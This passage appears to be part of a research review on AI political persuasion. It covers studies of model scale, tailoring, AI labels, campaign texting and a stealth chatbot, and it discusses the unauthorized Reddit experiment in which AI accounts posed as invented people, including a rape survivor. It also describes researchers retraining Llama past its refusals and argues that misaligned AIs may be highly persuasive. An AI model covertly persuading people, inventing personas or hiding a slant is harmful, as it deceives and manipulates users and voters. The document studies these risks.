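These texts came from ordinary use of AI rather than a campaign. People edited the AI paragraphs only 23% of the time and preferred them to their own in 63% of cases. But readers rated the opinions in the AI versions as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. Warning people about such changes did not reliably make them edit more. If many people ask a chatbot to write up their views on regulating AI, the debate could become more strident on both sides without anyone planning it.

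### Bigger models and better messages

AI companies have generally improved their models by making them larger. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models also write more persuasive messages, using 24 models and 25,982 Americans in April and May 2024. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, the internal numbers that a model learns in training. The largest were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, then among the strongest available. Their makers keep their sizes secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters, a deliberately low figure. Each model wrote three messages on each of ten issues, such as tighter border restrictions and abolishing the electoral college.

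A message from a model of average size moved readers' views by 5.8 points. Across the whole range of sizes, a tenfold increase was associated with a gain of about 2.9 points, but most of the improvement came among the smaller models. Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus. No model's messages significantly outperformed a set of human-written messages that earlier research had found persuasive.

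On the curve that best fitted the results, a model ten times larger than the assumed 300 billion parameters would gain less than one point, and a model a hundred times larger would gain about 1.25 points. The forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve, since another type of curve that fitted less well implied a gain of perhaps 5 points.

One likely reason for the levelling off is that the largest models had no room left to improve on the basic requirements of the task. The researchers scored every message on whether it was readable, stayed on topic and argued for the correct side. Many of the smallest models failed at this, while the largest already had full marks. After the researchers adjusted for these scores, size no longer significantly predicted persuasion. Larger models may have been more persuasive mainly because they met these basic requirements.

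Persuasiveness varied more between messages than between models, with standard deviations of 3.4 and 1.0 points. A message one standard deviation better than average would move readers by about 9 points instead of 6. A campaign might gain more from generating a hundred drafts, testing them on a survey panel and sending the best one than from paying for a better model. Guessing which draft is best is less useful than testing. When Bai and colleagues asked people to choose the most persuasive of five AI messages, the chosen messages beat randomly selected ones by only 0.9 points, which could be due to chance.

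*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* points out that the 24-model experiment covered only single messages and models from 2024. The available newer results don't suggest a large increase in persuasiveness. In the UK conversation experiments described earlier, static messages by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved people by 6 to 7 points, though the issues were different. There is still little evidence on static messages from the strongest models of 2026.

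None of the 24 models was trained specifically to persuade, and such training might raise the limit on their persuasiveness. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) used a small version of Meta's Llama. It kept refusing to write persuasively, even after a modification meant to stop refusals, so they first trained it on text from conspiracy websites. They then trained it on persuasive arguments and showed its texts to American readers. The texts shifted opinions 73% more than those from the version trained only on the conspiracy text.

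The experiment had 835 participants in five groups, and the researchers did not preregister their analysis. GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones, which conflicts with most other studies. The result is a reason to test small, specially trained models further, but it is weak evidence about how persuasive they can become.

### Messages tailored to the reader

AI can also write a different message for every reader. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested whether this makes messages more persuasive. They gave GPT-4 up to nine facts about a participant, such as age, education and party, and had it write a tailored message in real time. Other participants received a message tailored to incorrect facts, or a generic one. The table shows how many points each type of message moved participants compared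 with a control group.

| Issue | Generic | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to incorrect facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

Overall, tailored messages were no better than generic ones, and on China and NATO they were significantly worse. Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader did not help either. Perhaps the best arguments for a policy appeal to most people, so tailoring replaces them with weaker ones. GPT-4 may also have relied on stereotypes of groups such as older Republicans.

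Of the issues in the table, digital privacy is the closest to AI regulation. The messages about it argued against strengthening people's privacy rights. A 200-word message raised average support for that position by nearly half, from a very low starting level.

Argyle and colleagues found much the same in May 2024, with 3,681 Americans and two divisive topics, immigration and teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view through a generic message, a tailored message, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique that draws out a person's own reasons to change. Most versions moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points. The interview was generally the weakest and had no significant effect on views about immigration, while the other three did about equally well.

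These experiments may have been too small to show the advantage of conversation seen in the UK. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points. Conversation would have added roughly that much to the 3-point effect of their messages if its proportional advantage had been the same as in the UK.

Most of the large experiments on policy arguments have found little or no gain from tailoring messages to the reader, though some other studies have found a benefit. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that messages matched to people's personalities or values can be more persuasive than generic ones. Dalmiere and colleagues describe four experiments in which personalized ChatGPT messages had more influence than generic ones, but the topics included exercise and charitable giving, where a reason that persuades one person may not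 matter to another. If tailoring adds little to policy arguments, rules that keep personal data away from political campaigns would probably do little to weaken an AI-written campaign against an AI bill, though they may be worth having for other reasons.

### Labelling the author as an AI

A law could instead require campaigns to label AI-written text, in the hope that readers will discount it. The European Union's AI Act includes labelling requirements, and members of the US Congress have proposed similar ones. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies, on subjects such as geoengineering and the legal liability of social media platforms. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the message,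 others that a human policy expert had, and the rest were not told who wrote it.

Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points. People who saw the AI label moved almost exactly as far as those who saw no label, and the results ruled out a difference of more than about two points in either direction. They moved 1.0 point less than people who saw the human label, a difference that could be due to chance. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate the message seemed or on whether people would share it. Of those who saw the AI label, 95% believed it, so they had noticed it. Older participants were a partial exception and moved about three points less with the AI label than with the human one.

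The 9.74-point change was measured from before to after reading, without a control group, so it isn't directly comparable with the 5.8 points in the 24-model experiment. The researchers chose policies on which few people have firm views, because a label can only weaken a message that is persuasive without it. The label called the AI an expert, which may have made it more flattering than a legal notice would be.

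Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, used a plainer label and a better sample of 3,861 British adults recruited at random by a survey company. In mid-2024, participants read an article about universal basic income that resembled a BBC News page. Half saw a note at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated the report. The note lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by about 4% of the scale and interest in the policy by about 3%, but did not detectably change support for it. Because everyone read an article, the experiment cannot show whether the article persuaded anyone, so there may have been no persuasive effect for the label to reduce.

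*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that an AI label made no difference in chatbot conversations either. Labelling rules are therefore unlikely to protect voters from a persuasive AI-written leaflet, since readers seem to respond to the argument, which the label doesn't change. The label also shows only that AI was used, not who sponsored the message, so an AI company's leaflet against a licensing bill would carry the same notice as a safety group's leaflet supporting it.

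Labels on AI-written messages might do more against fake crowds. Bai and colleagues warn that AI could impersonate large numbers of people in online discussions and letters to officials. This would mislead readers about how many people hold a view, and labels could expose the deception even if every message remained convincing. These experiments did not test whether labels would have that effect. However, people running fake accounts would be unlikely to label their messages, and citizens who used a chatbot to write up their own opinions would have to label theirs too.

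### Cheap text and scarce attention

A static message has about two-thirds the effect of a conversation but is far easier to distribute. It fits into a post or an email, readers can forward it, and nobody has to type a reply. Suppose a group that opposes an AI bill can contact a million people. If 2% of them read a message that moves them by 6 points, the average shift is 0.12 points. If 0.2% accept an invitation to chat and move by 9 points, the average shift is 0.018 points. The chatbot produces a larger average shift only if more than two-thirds as many people talk to it as would have read the message.

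AI makes writing political messages almost free, but writing was never a large part of a campaign's costs. A campaign needs only one good message to send to a million people, and a competent person can write it in an afternoon. AI's messages are at best slightly more persuasive and tailoring them adds little, so the main benefit to such a campaign is saving roughly an afternoon of a writer's pay.

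AI saves much more for a campaign that has to hide its size. Such a campaign needs its comments to differ, because a thousand identical ones are obviously the work of one organization. Writing a thousand different comments by hand, so that they can pass for the work of a thousand people, used to take a staff.

However many messages a campaign produces, they can persuade only the people who read them. The experiments showed each message to people who had agreed to take a survey, and Dalmiere and colleagues told participants to spend at least 45 seconds on each text. Argyle and colleagues caution that the effects might shrink when people see such messages among more distractions. Extra messages also compete with one another for the same readers, and the other side can produce just as many. If a million posts reach the same 20,000 readers as a thousand posts would have, the campaign gains only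 repetition. Most of these experiments didn't test the effect of repetition, because they showed people a single message on each issue.

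## The unauthorized Reddit experiment of 2025

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested AI-written arguments on Reddit users who, unlike people taking a survey, did not know they were being studied. The researchers posted the arguments on r/changemyview, a forum with nearly four million members, from accounts that looked like those of ordinary users. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and its volunteer moderators did not know about the experiment until it was over.

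On r/changemyview, a member posts an opinion for others to argue against, and every direct reply has to challenge some part of it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster responds with a delta (Δ) and, according to *Winning Arguments* (2016), an explanation of how and why the view changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms each delta and publicly ranks the members who have earned the most. Researchers like the forum because they can count deltas instead of asking people whether they changed their minds.

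### How the accounts worked

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an anonymous draft by the researchers, describes the method. Their software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each of the others one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies were based only on the post. Personalized replies also used another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the person's last 100 posts and comments. Community-styled replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained by the team on older comments that had earned deltas. The generic and personalized replies came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

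For every post, the software produced 16 candidate replies, and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament. The winning reply usually appeared about 15 minutes later and never sooner than 10. The researchers say one of them reviewed every comment.

The team started with 34 accounts, according to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025). Within two weeks, Reddit had hidden the comments of 21 of them from other users. The remaining 13 accounts together posted 10 to 15 comments a day, on a forum that averaged 7,000 a day.

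Sources differ on the number of comments. The moderators put it at about 1,700, while The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed a public archive of 1,532 comments on 1,515 threads. In that archive the accounts almost never commented twice in the same thread, so the experiment tested static messages more than conversation.

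Many of the comments included an invented life story. The instructions, quoted in Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, told the models not to lie about facts and real events but allowed them to make up a persona and past experiences. One account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a third as someone who worked at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed used an AI model to label the archive and found that 43% of the comments claimed some identity in the first person and about 65% appealed to personal experience.

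### The delta rates

The researchers compared the AI comments with direct replies from the forum's ordinary users. The table's last column gives the 95% confidence interval, the range of rates reasonably compatible with the data.

| Type of comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalized | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community-styled | 9.0% | 5–14% |
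| Human | 2.7% | 2–3% |

On these figures, the AI did three to six times as well as people. The personalized replies also had a higher success rate than 99% of regular commenters and 98% of "experts", the regular commenters who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

Tailoring replies to guesses about the poster's age and politics made no detectable difference, as in most of the large experiments on tailored policy messages. Training on successful comments did not help either, much as in the UK conversation experiments. The resulting community-styled replies earned the fewest deltas of the three types.

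### How large was the advantage over people?

Among posters who give deltas, *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes those who abandon their view from those who qualify it and those who merely concede a good point. In an example from the researchers' draft, someone who wanted higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects gave a delta to a comment for raising factors they had ignored, but may still have wanted the higher pay. Deltas can't be converted into points on a 100-point scale or into a binary shift.

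Awarding a delta is also a public courtesy to a stranger who has put effort into a reply. Courtesy should raise the rate for human comments too, so it can't easily explain a sixfold gap by itself. But it may have favoured the invented identities, since refusing to concede anything to an apparent rape survivor would feel unkind.

The figures also leave out more than half of the draft's 1,061 posts, because the researchers discarded every post that was later deleted, which left 478. Munger, in *do not worry about ethical implications*, objects that the AI may have done best on the posts that survived, and that this could explain the entire effect. It probably can't, because if the three groups were about equal in size, the 478 posts yielded roughly 70 deltas. Even if the 583 deleted posts yielded none, the rate over all 1,061 would be 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate. The Decoder's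 totals give a rate of 7.7%.

Even so, a drop from about 15% to about 7% would matter a great deal for the comparison with experts. The community-styled replies, at 9%, ranked only at the 75th percentile of that group, so a rate of 7% would rank lower still. The draft suggested that its results were approaching thresholds that experts link to existential risk from AI. Munger calls the 99th-percentile figure meaningless, partly because few people put as much work into a comment as went into the AI comments. These had a median length of 226 words, and each was the best of 16 attempts, while the human rate includes replies typed in a minute on a phone.

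*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) gives a higher human baseline, putting the typical success rate of counterarguments on the forum at 10% to 15%. That figure may come from a more selective set of comments, so it doesn't show that the 2.7% baseline is wrong. Against the higher baseline, though, the generic and personalized replies would have only a modest lead, and the community-styled ones would be behind.

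Willison doubts that the experiment compared AI with humans. It may have compared debaters who could invent useful personal histories with debaters who mostly used their real ones. To separate the effect of AI from the effect of invented personas, the researchers would have needed AI replies without personas or human replies with them. Outsiders also cannot recheck the delta rates, because the public archive does not show which kind of reply each comment was.

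Some of the "humans" may also have been using AI. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) points out that the comparison assumes they were not. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person’*, suggest that the models may have been persuading other models. Some deltas could then record one program agreeing with another, but Alpert and Adams don't estimate how many.

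Nobody followed up with the posters to check whether they still held their new views. Most of the AI's effect in the UK contest with expert persuaders had worn off within months, so there is no reason to assume that the changes of view marked by deltas lasted. The researchers never published a full paper, so the result has not been peer reviewed. The AI comments probably did better than the average human comment, but it is unknown how they would have done against people who put in as much effort and were as free to lie.

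### The ethical dispute

The University of Zurich's ethics committee for the arts and social sciences had reviewed the plan in April 2024, as one of four studies on using AI to reduce political polarization. As Retraction Watch reported in *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning as ethics committee moves to ‘stricter review’* (2025), the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the team broke the forum's rules.

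Responsibility for the experiment is less clear than its usual label, "the Zurich experiment", implies. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports the university's statement that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that none of its researchers or students were working on it at the time. Alpert and Adams add that the committee had reviewed a plan for arguments based on values, and that the team switched to personalized replies without seeking a new review.

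The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after finishing the experiment. More than a month of talks followed. The Atlantic reported that the moderators wanted an apology and a promise not to publish, and that the researchers refused. The moderators complained to the university, and on 26 April they told the forum about the experiment.

The university first gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but it described the risks, including trauma, as minimal and considered the findings too important to suppress. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands, and the company banned the accounts. Within days the researchers had decided not to publish. They apologized, and Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reported that they had permanently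 stopped using the data. The ethics committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. The university's internal investigation was still open when Swissinfo published its report.

The researchers defended the experiment by arguing that people behave differently once they know somebody is trying to persuade them, and that a malicious operator would not ask for consent. They also argued that members of the forum had asked for counterarguments, and that a dozen or so comments a day were negligible among thousands. Their point about realism is fair, since they were trying to find out what happens without paid volunteers.

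The rest of the defence is weaker. Somebody who asks for counterarguments has not agreed to be profiled by a stranger's software or to read an invented account of a rape. The moderators said they would have refused permission, but that is a poor reason not to ask. The team also falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent. The researchers said none of the comments advocated harmful positions, but The Decoder describes one that argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

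There were also other ways to study the question. Alpert and Adams note that OpenAI had used material from the same forum, but asked recruited testers to evaluate the arguments. This deceives nobody, but rating an argument is different from giving up one's own opinion. Researchers can also hide the persuasion inside a longer study that people have agreed to join, as Kalla (2026) did in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

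### From a debating forum to a fight over policy

The experiment's most useful finding may be that, according to the draft, forum members never raised the suspicion that AI had written the comments. The accounts collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation. Survey participants had already mistaken AI messages for human ones, but these readers debated regularly on the forum and had four months to become suspicious. Reddit's defences did better, stopping 21 of the 34 accounts, but the researchers were able to run the experiment with the other 13.

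The Reddit experiment also complicates the UK contest's evidence on sockpuppets. In that contest, the AI lost its lead over coached debaters once it had to write at human speed and length. The AI on r/changemyview also had to pass for human, but people there expect long, considered replies, so it could still include plenty of facts. Its accounts could wait 15 minutes and then post a couple of hundred words, and Jaidka and Ahmed found that three-quarters of the comments referred to outside sources such as laws or research. A covert campaign would lose more of the AI's advantage in a quick exchange of one-line replies.

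The delta rates are a poor guide to how well AI would persuade people in a hostile argument over, say, an AI licensing bill. Posters on r/changemyview have said they might be wrong and asked for replies, so they read them. People arguing about a bill mostly want to win, so they may not read a 226-word answer, and they gain nothing by admitting in public that it persuaded them.

The AI also argued against whatever each poster believed. Its 137 deltas covered subjects from dangerous dogs to the housing crisis, and two deltas on the same subject could mark opposite changes of mind. A campaign against the licensing bill would need every change of mind to be against the bill, so it could use only threads that the bill's supporters had started.

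Such a campaign would try to persuade the thread's silent readers more than the person it was answering. Those readers far outnumber the people who post, and the experiment did not measure their opinions. They might be easier to persuade, since they have no public position to defend, or they might skim past a long comment by a stranger.

A political fight also gives people a motive to investigate. The bill's supporters would gain a great deal by showing that its most sympathetic critic did not exist, whereas nobody on r/changemyview stood to gain by checking whether a commenter really worked at a domestic violence shelter. Reddit users were angry at academics who had no stake in the arguments, and a company or lobby caught doing the same thing could expect a worse reaction.

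## Field evidence on AI persuasion in everyday settings

In 2026, an eight-week experiment and the US midterm campaigns provided the first good evidence on what AI persuasion achieves when people have not sought out a political argument. The posters on r/changemyview had asked strangers to argue with them, but most people open a chatbot for help with something else, and most people who get a text message from a campaign never reply.

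### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

The political scientist Joshua Kalla ran the most direct test so far of whether a chatbot can change political views during ordinary use. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The stealth group spent eight weeks with a custom-built chatbot. Whenever a conversation happened to touch on a particular economic policy, the chatbot argued against the person's prior view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The comparison group used an unmodified chatbot. The overt group did too, and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly argued against their view.

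Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one overt conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. When people had to answer for or against the policy, stealth persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the overt conversation by 21. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, stealth persuasion would move the average answer by a little under 1 point and the overt conversation would move it by 9.

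Those 9 points are close to the usual result in survey experiments. They make the tiny stealth effect more informative because they show that these participants could be persuaded on this policy.

Timing may explain a little of the difference. The overt conversation came last, while the effect of anything the stealth chatbot said in the first week had most of the eight weeks to fade. But in the UK experiments, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month, so fading alone could hardly reduce 0.36 to 0.034.

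If the three groups were roughly equal in size, each had about a thousand people, and chance could easily produce a difference of 0.034 between two groups that size. The true effect of the stealth chatbot could therefore be zero, or perhaps three times the estimate. It is very unlikely to be close to the effect of the overt conversation.

It is less clear why stealth had so little effect. The policy may seldom have come up. If one user in ten had a conversation as effective as the overt one, and the other nine never mentioned the subject, the average effect would be 0.036. Or most users may have met the slanted remarks and barely responded, either because a chatbot that has to avoid notice can't argue forcefully or because some users noticed and discounted what it said. The averages fit both explanations. If the topic was rare, the same chatbot could become much more influential during a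 national argument that had everyone asking about the policy. More questions would make less difference if the remarks themselves were weak.

Covert promotion has worked better in shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants browsed a real catalogue of e-books and chose one to receive. When a chatbot could promote sponsored books in any way, 61.2% of participants chose one, far more than when the sponsored books were only placed among the options. When participants were offered a dollar in place of their book, the promotion did not significantly change how many preferred to keep the book, so those who received the promotion seem to have been about as happy with their choice as those who did not.

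Everyone in that experiment had come to choose a book, so the subject always came up, and few people have firm views about e-books they haven't read. Kalla's participants already had an opinion on the policy and had to bring it up themselves. A slanted chatbot probably has the most influence over people who ask it directly about something on which they are undecided.

### Texts and phone calls from an AI

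Only the company that runs a chatbot, or the model itself, can slant millions of everyday conversations. A political campaign has to start the conversation itself, and in 2026 a growing number of American campaigns tried to do this by text message.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how campaigns give a language model approved material and instructions on how to engage voters. The model can then hold thousands of conversations in a day, which campaigns use to record what voters care about and sometimes to try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used the technology even though he described himself as "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block data centres that lacked local support. He called the decision probably the most complicated of his campaign.

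In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Tom Carroll, the head of the AI texting company Convos, says his bots start with a short text that introduces them and asks a question. If the voter answers, the AI replies within 30 seconds, in any language. Convos worked on 10 campaigns in its first year and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026.

Few voters reply to political texts from AI chatbots. In the 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court race, a group called Defend Our Courts used a Convos chatbot to promote the candidate Chris Taylor to people it had identified as undecided. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9%. Tadepalli cites a midterm campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters responded. Marty Santalucia, a partner in another AI texting firm, told WNYC that 5% to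 10% of people respond, though he has a commercial interest in a high figure.

虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in the journal *Science*, reports on another invitation to talk politics with an AI, which only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to accept, again 0.9%.

A response also may not lead to a conversation, since it can be one word telling the sender to stop. In the campaign Tadepalli cites, 10% to 20% of those who responded stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand people on the list. Even an hour of texting may consist of a handful of messages with long gaps between them, which would take less attention than the nine-minute conversations in the UK experiments.

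Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* describes research in which ordinary campaign texts also had only a small effect on whether people voted. An AI that can answer questions might have a larger effect, but only on people who ask them.

Campaigns may also lose favor with voters who dislike the method, and Parsi's hesitation suggests that at least one candidate had considered this. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most studies of AI persuasion make people sit through it and then measure their opinions, but not whether they consider it legitimate. Their own experiment, in the United States and Britain, examined how people judge such outreach, and they describe penalties for persuasion and for using AI.

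A phone call might hold people's attention better than a text. Researchers at Brigham Young University and Purdue University tested AI calls on about 4,300 American adults and published the results in the journal PNAS. The Russian newspaper Век reports in *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026) that each call lasted two or three minutes and concerned either defence spending or aid to the poor. Software converted the person's speech to text, GPT-4o composed an answer, and one of 14 synthetic voices read it aloud. The AI asked what the person thought, then gave several arguments for the opposite view.

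On average, opinions moved toward the AI's side, and they moved further on defence than on aid. The researchers were mainly interested in gender. *The Sound of Persuasion* explains that men and women who try to persuade people usually differ in what they say as well as how they sound, so the researchers gave every AI caller the same instructions and varied only the voice. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive.

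Although this experiment used the telephone, it was closer to a survey experiment than to a campaign. The people called had agreed to take part, and the researchers had told them beforehand that they would be dealing with an AI, though the caller did not identify itself as one. The results suggest that even a three-minute call can change opinions, but they don't show how many people would stay on the line if an AI called them uninvited.

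### AI adverts and the midterm results

According to Tadepalli, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts in the 2026 midterms. About 90% of it came from Republicans, who lost badly, and he says the campaigns admitted the adverts were not very effective. He argues that if the adverts had changed many minds, there should have been a late swing that opinion polls partly missed, and Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, he finds that polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

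The argument is reasonable evidence against an enormous effect, because somebody would have noticed if AI adverts had moved most of the electorate by 10 points. But we can't use it to detect a modest effect, because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the adverts, and they might have lost by more. They would also presumably have spent much of the same money on ordinary adverts, so the relevant comparison is between an advert made with AI and the ordinary one it replaced.

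The polls don't settle whether the adverts worked. Any advert that worked before a poll would already have affected its result, and polls go wrong for many reasons besides voters changing their minds late. An error of four points in the Democrats' favour could easily hide a gain of half a point for Republicans.

Election wins don't show that AI texts work, either. Democrats such as Parsi were using them in a year when their party did well, so someone could wrongly credit the texts for those results. Defend Our Courts raised $5 million for three Pennsylvania judges in 2025, and all three won, but that doesn't show that the money elected them. With response rates near 1%, the effect of texting would be far too small to see in a statewide result.

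A campaign could measure the effect fairly easily by leaving a random tenth of its list without texts, then surveying both groups or checking the public record of who voted. That record shows only turnout, so measuring persuasion would require the survey. A campaign that texts a million people might need to survey a great many of them to detect such a small difference.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

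Campaigns decide how to spend money partly by comparing what different methods cost per supporter gained. According to Simon, Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods.

The estimate draws on experiments that PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* describes. In one, some participants heard from a teacher who gave a personal reason for supporting an immigration policy. Others talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which either posed as a human or identified itself as an AI. Participants rated the policy immediately afterwards and five weeks later. Another experiment used the same methods on other issues, including which restrooms transgender people may use. The chatbots were about as persuasive as the traditional messages, so their lower estimated cost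 did not come from more persuasive arguments.

The cost per persuaded voter is the price of contacting someone, divided by the share of those contacted who take part in a conversation, and then by the share of conversations that change a mind. The table applies this formula to text messages, using the response rates reported above. The other numbers are illustrative assumptions: a text costs 3 cents, 15% of those who respond have a real conversation, and one conversation in five wins a supporter.

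| Response rate | Where the rate comes from | Conversations per million texts | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Top of Santalucia's range | 15,000 | $10 |
| 1.7% | Midterm campaign cited by Tadepalli | 2,550 | $59 |
| 0.9% | Wisconsin Supreme Court race | 1,350 | $111 |

At a response rate of 10%, the chatbot costs a tenth as much as traditional campaigning, but at the Wisconsin rate it costs slightly more, even though the quality of the AI's arguments is the same in every row.

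Chen and colleagues used a model from 2024. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* has since found newer chatbots more persuasive than adverts, which should lower the cost. But doubling a chatbot's persuasiveness only halves the cost, and a campaign could achieve the same by doubling a response rate of 0.9%, perhaps with a better opening question.

The number of people a campaign can text also limits how many voters it can persuade, however low the cost per voter. PsyPost notes that traditional methods are currently easier to use on a large scale. In the table's middle row, a million texts persuade 510 people. At that rate, persuading 50,000 would take 98 million texts, more than twice the population of any US state. A television advert persuades a smaller share of those who see it, but it can reach most of a state in a week.

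### Whether experiments overstate the danger

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk AI persuasion poses to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Simon also expects several obstacles to limit AI's influence, including the difficulty of getting people's attention. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had raised the same doubt about their own experiments.

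Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion". He argues that participants volunteer their attention, and that people willing to do that probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. The AI can also write long, coherent paragraphs to someone who trusts it by default, whereas a doorstep canvasser has to get a person's attention before they close the door.

This argument's claim about attention is convincing and supported by the response rates, but its claim about trust is weaker. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) attributes the persuasion to compelling messages rather than to belief in the AI's authority. Weakly held beliefs can't explain Kalla's result either, because the people who resisted the stealth chatbot came from the same pool as those who were persuaded in the overt conversation.

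*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found effects on petition signing as well as on opinions, which is a good reply to anyone who doubts that survey answers carry over into action. It does not answer the sceptics' main point, that most people wouldn't agree to a conversation with an AI, because its participants had already agreed to one.

People increasingly start the conversation themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot what a ballot measure would do is already giving the issue the attention that campaigns struggle to get. Campaign advisers have noticed, and NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that urged campaigns to set out their candidates' positions on specific issues more clearly online, so that chatbots would pick them up. The study also found that chatbots often cited YouTube clips of old interviews,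 so a forgotten television appearance can resurface in their answers.

A commentary on 虎嗅网 argues that if one AI system becomes the place where people search, shop and read about politics, its owner could gain great power even if each answer has only a slight effect. It adds that people have had similar fears about every new medium and have usually exaggerated them.

Kalla's figures show why a slight effect could matter. A shift of 1 percentage point on a binary measure among a million chatbot users is 10,000 people. On the assumptions in the table, the Wisconsin response rate would yield 270 persuaded voters from a million texts. The stealth chatbot had little persuasive effect, but it reached everyone in its group for eight weeks. The comparison is rough because the true stealth effect could be zero. If it is close to 1 point, though, a developer that slants its own chatbot could change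 far more minds than an outside group that sends texts. Neither the midterm results nor the response rates provide evidence about that case.

The experiment also covered only one economic policy for eight weeks, while some people will use the same chatbot for years. Over that time, the effect might build up, or users might learn to ignore the slant. A company with a stake in the outcome could slant answers on a dozen related questions, or leave inconvenient facts out of its summaries, which would be harder to notice than an argument. But a company that pushed everyone in one direction would waste much of its effort on people who already agreed. It would also have to hide the slant from journalists and researchers, who can ask the chatbot the same questions as everyone else.

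Future systems might also become better at getting attention. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a powerful AI could target a person's allies, constituents and social media as well as the person, who might be unable to avoid it. Refusing to talk to the chatbot would then offer little protection. Tadepalli's evidence doesn't rule this out, because he deliberately excludes cases such as an AI controlling what a platform recommends to its users.

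This argument is about systems that don't yet exist, and the evidence so far gives it little support. Santalucia says some voters talk to his firm's agent "for hours", but any canvass reaches a few talkative people. David Rand, one of the researchers behind the election experiments, told AIhub that getting people to engage at all is hard, though he expects chatbots to become a larger part of campaigning. If AI systems learn to win attention, one of the first signs should be a rise in the share of voters who answer a campaign's texts, which texting firms already track.

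## How far opinion on AI regulation can be moved

Most Americans already want more regulation of AI, so a company, lobby or AI system seeking less would have to argue against a majority. Because the large persuasion experiments mostly dealt with other subjects, any estimate of how far opinion on AI could move has to combine polls, a handful of studies about AI, and results from similar issues.

### Where opinion stands

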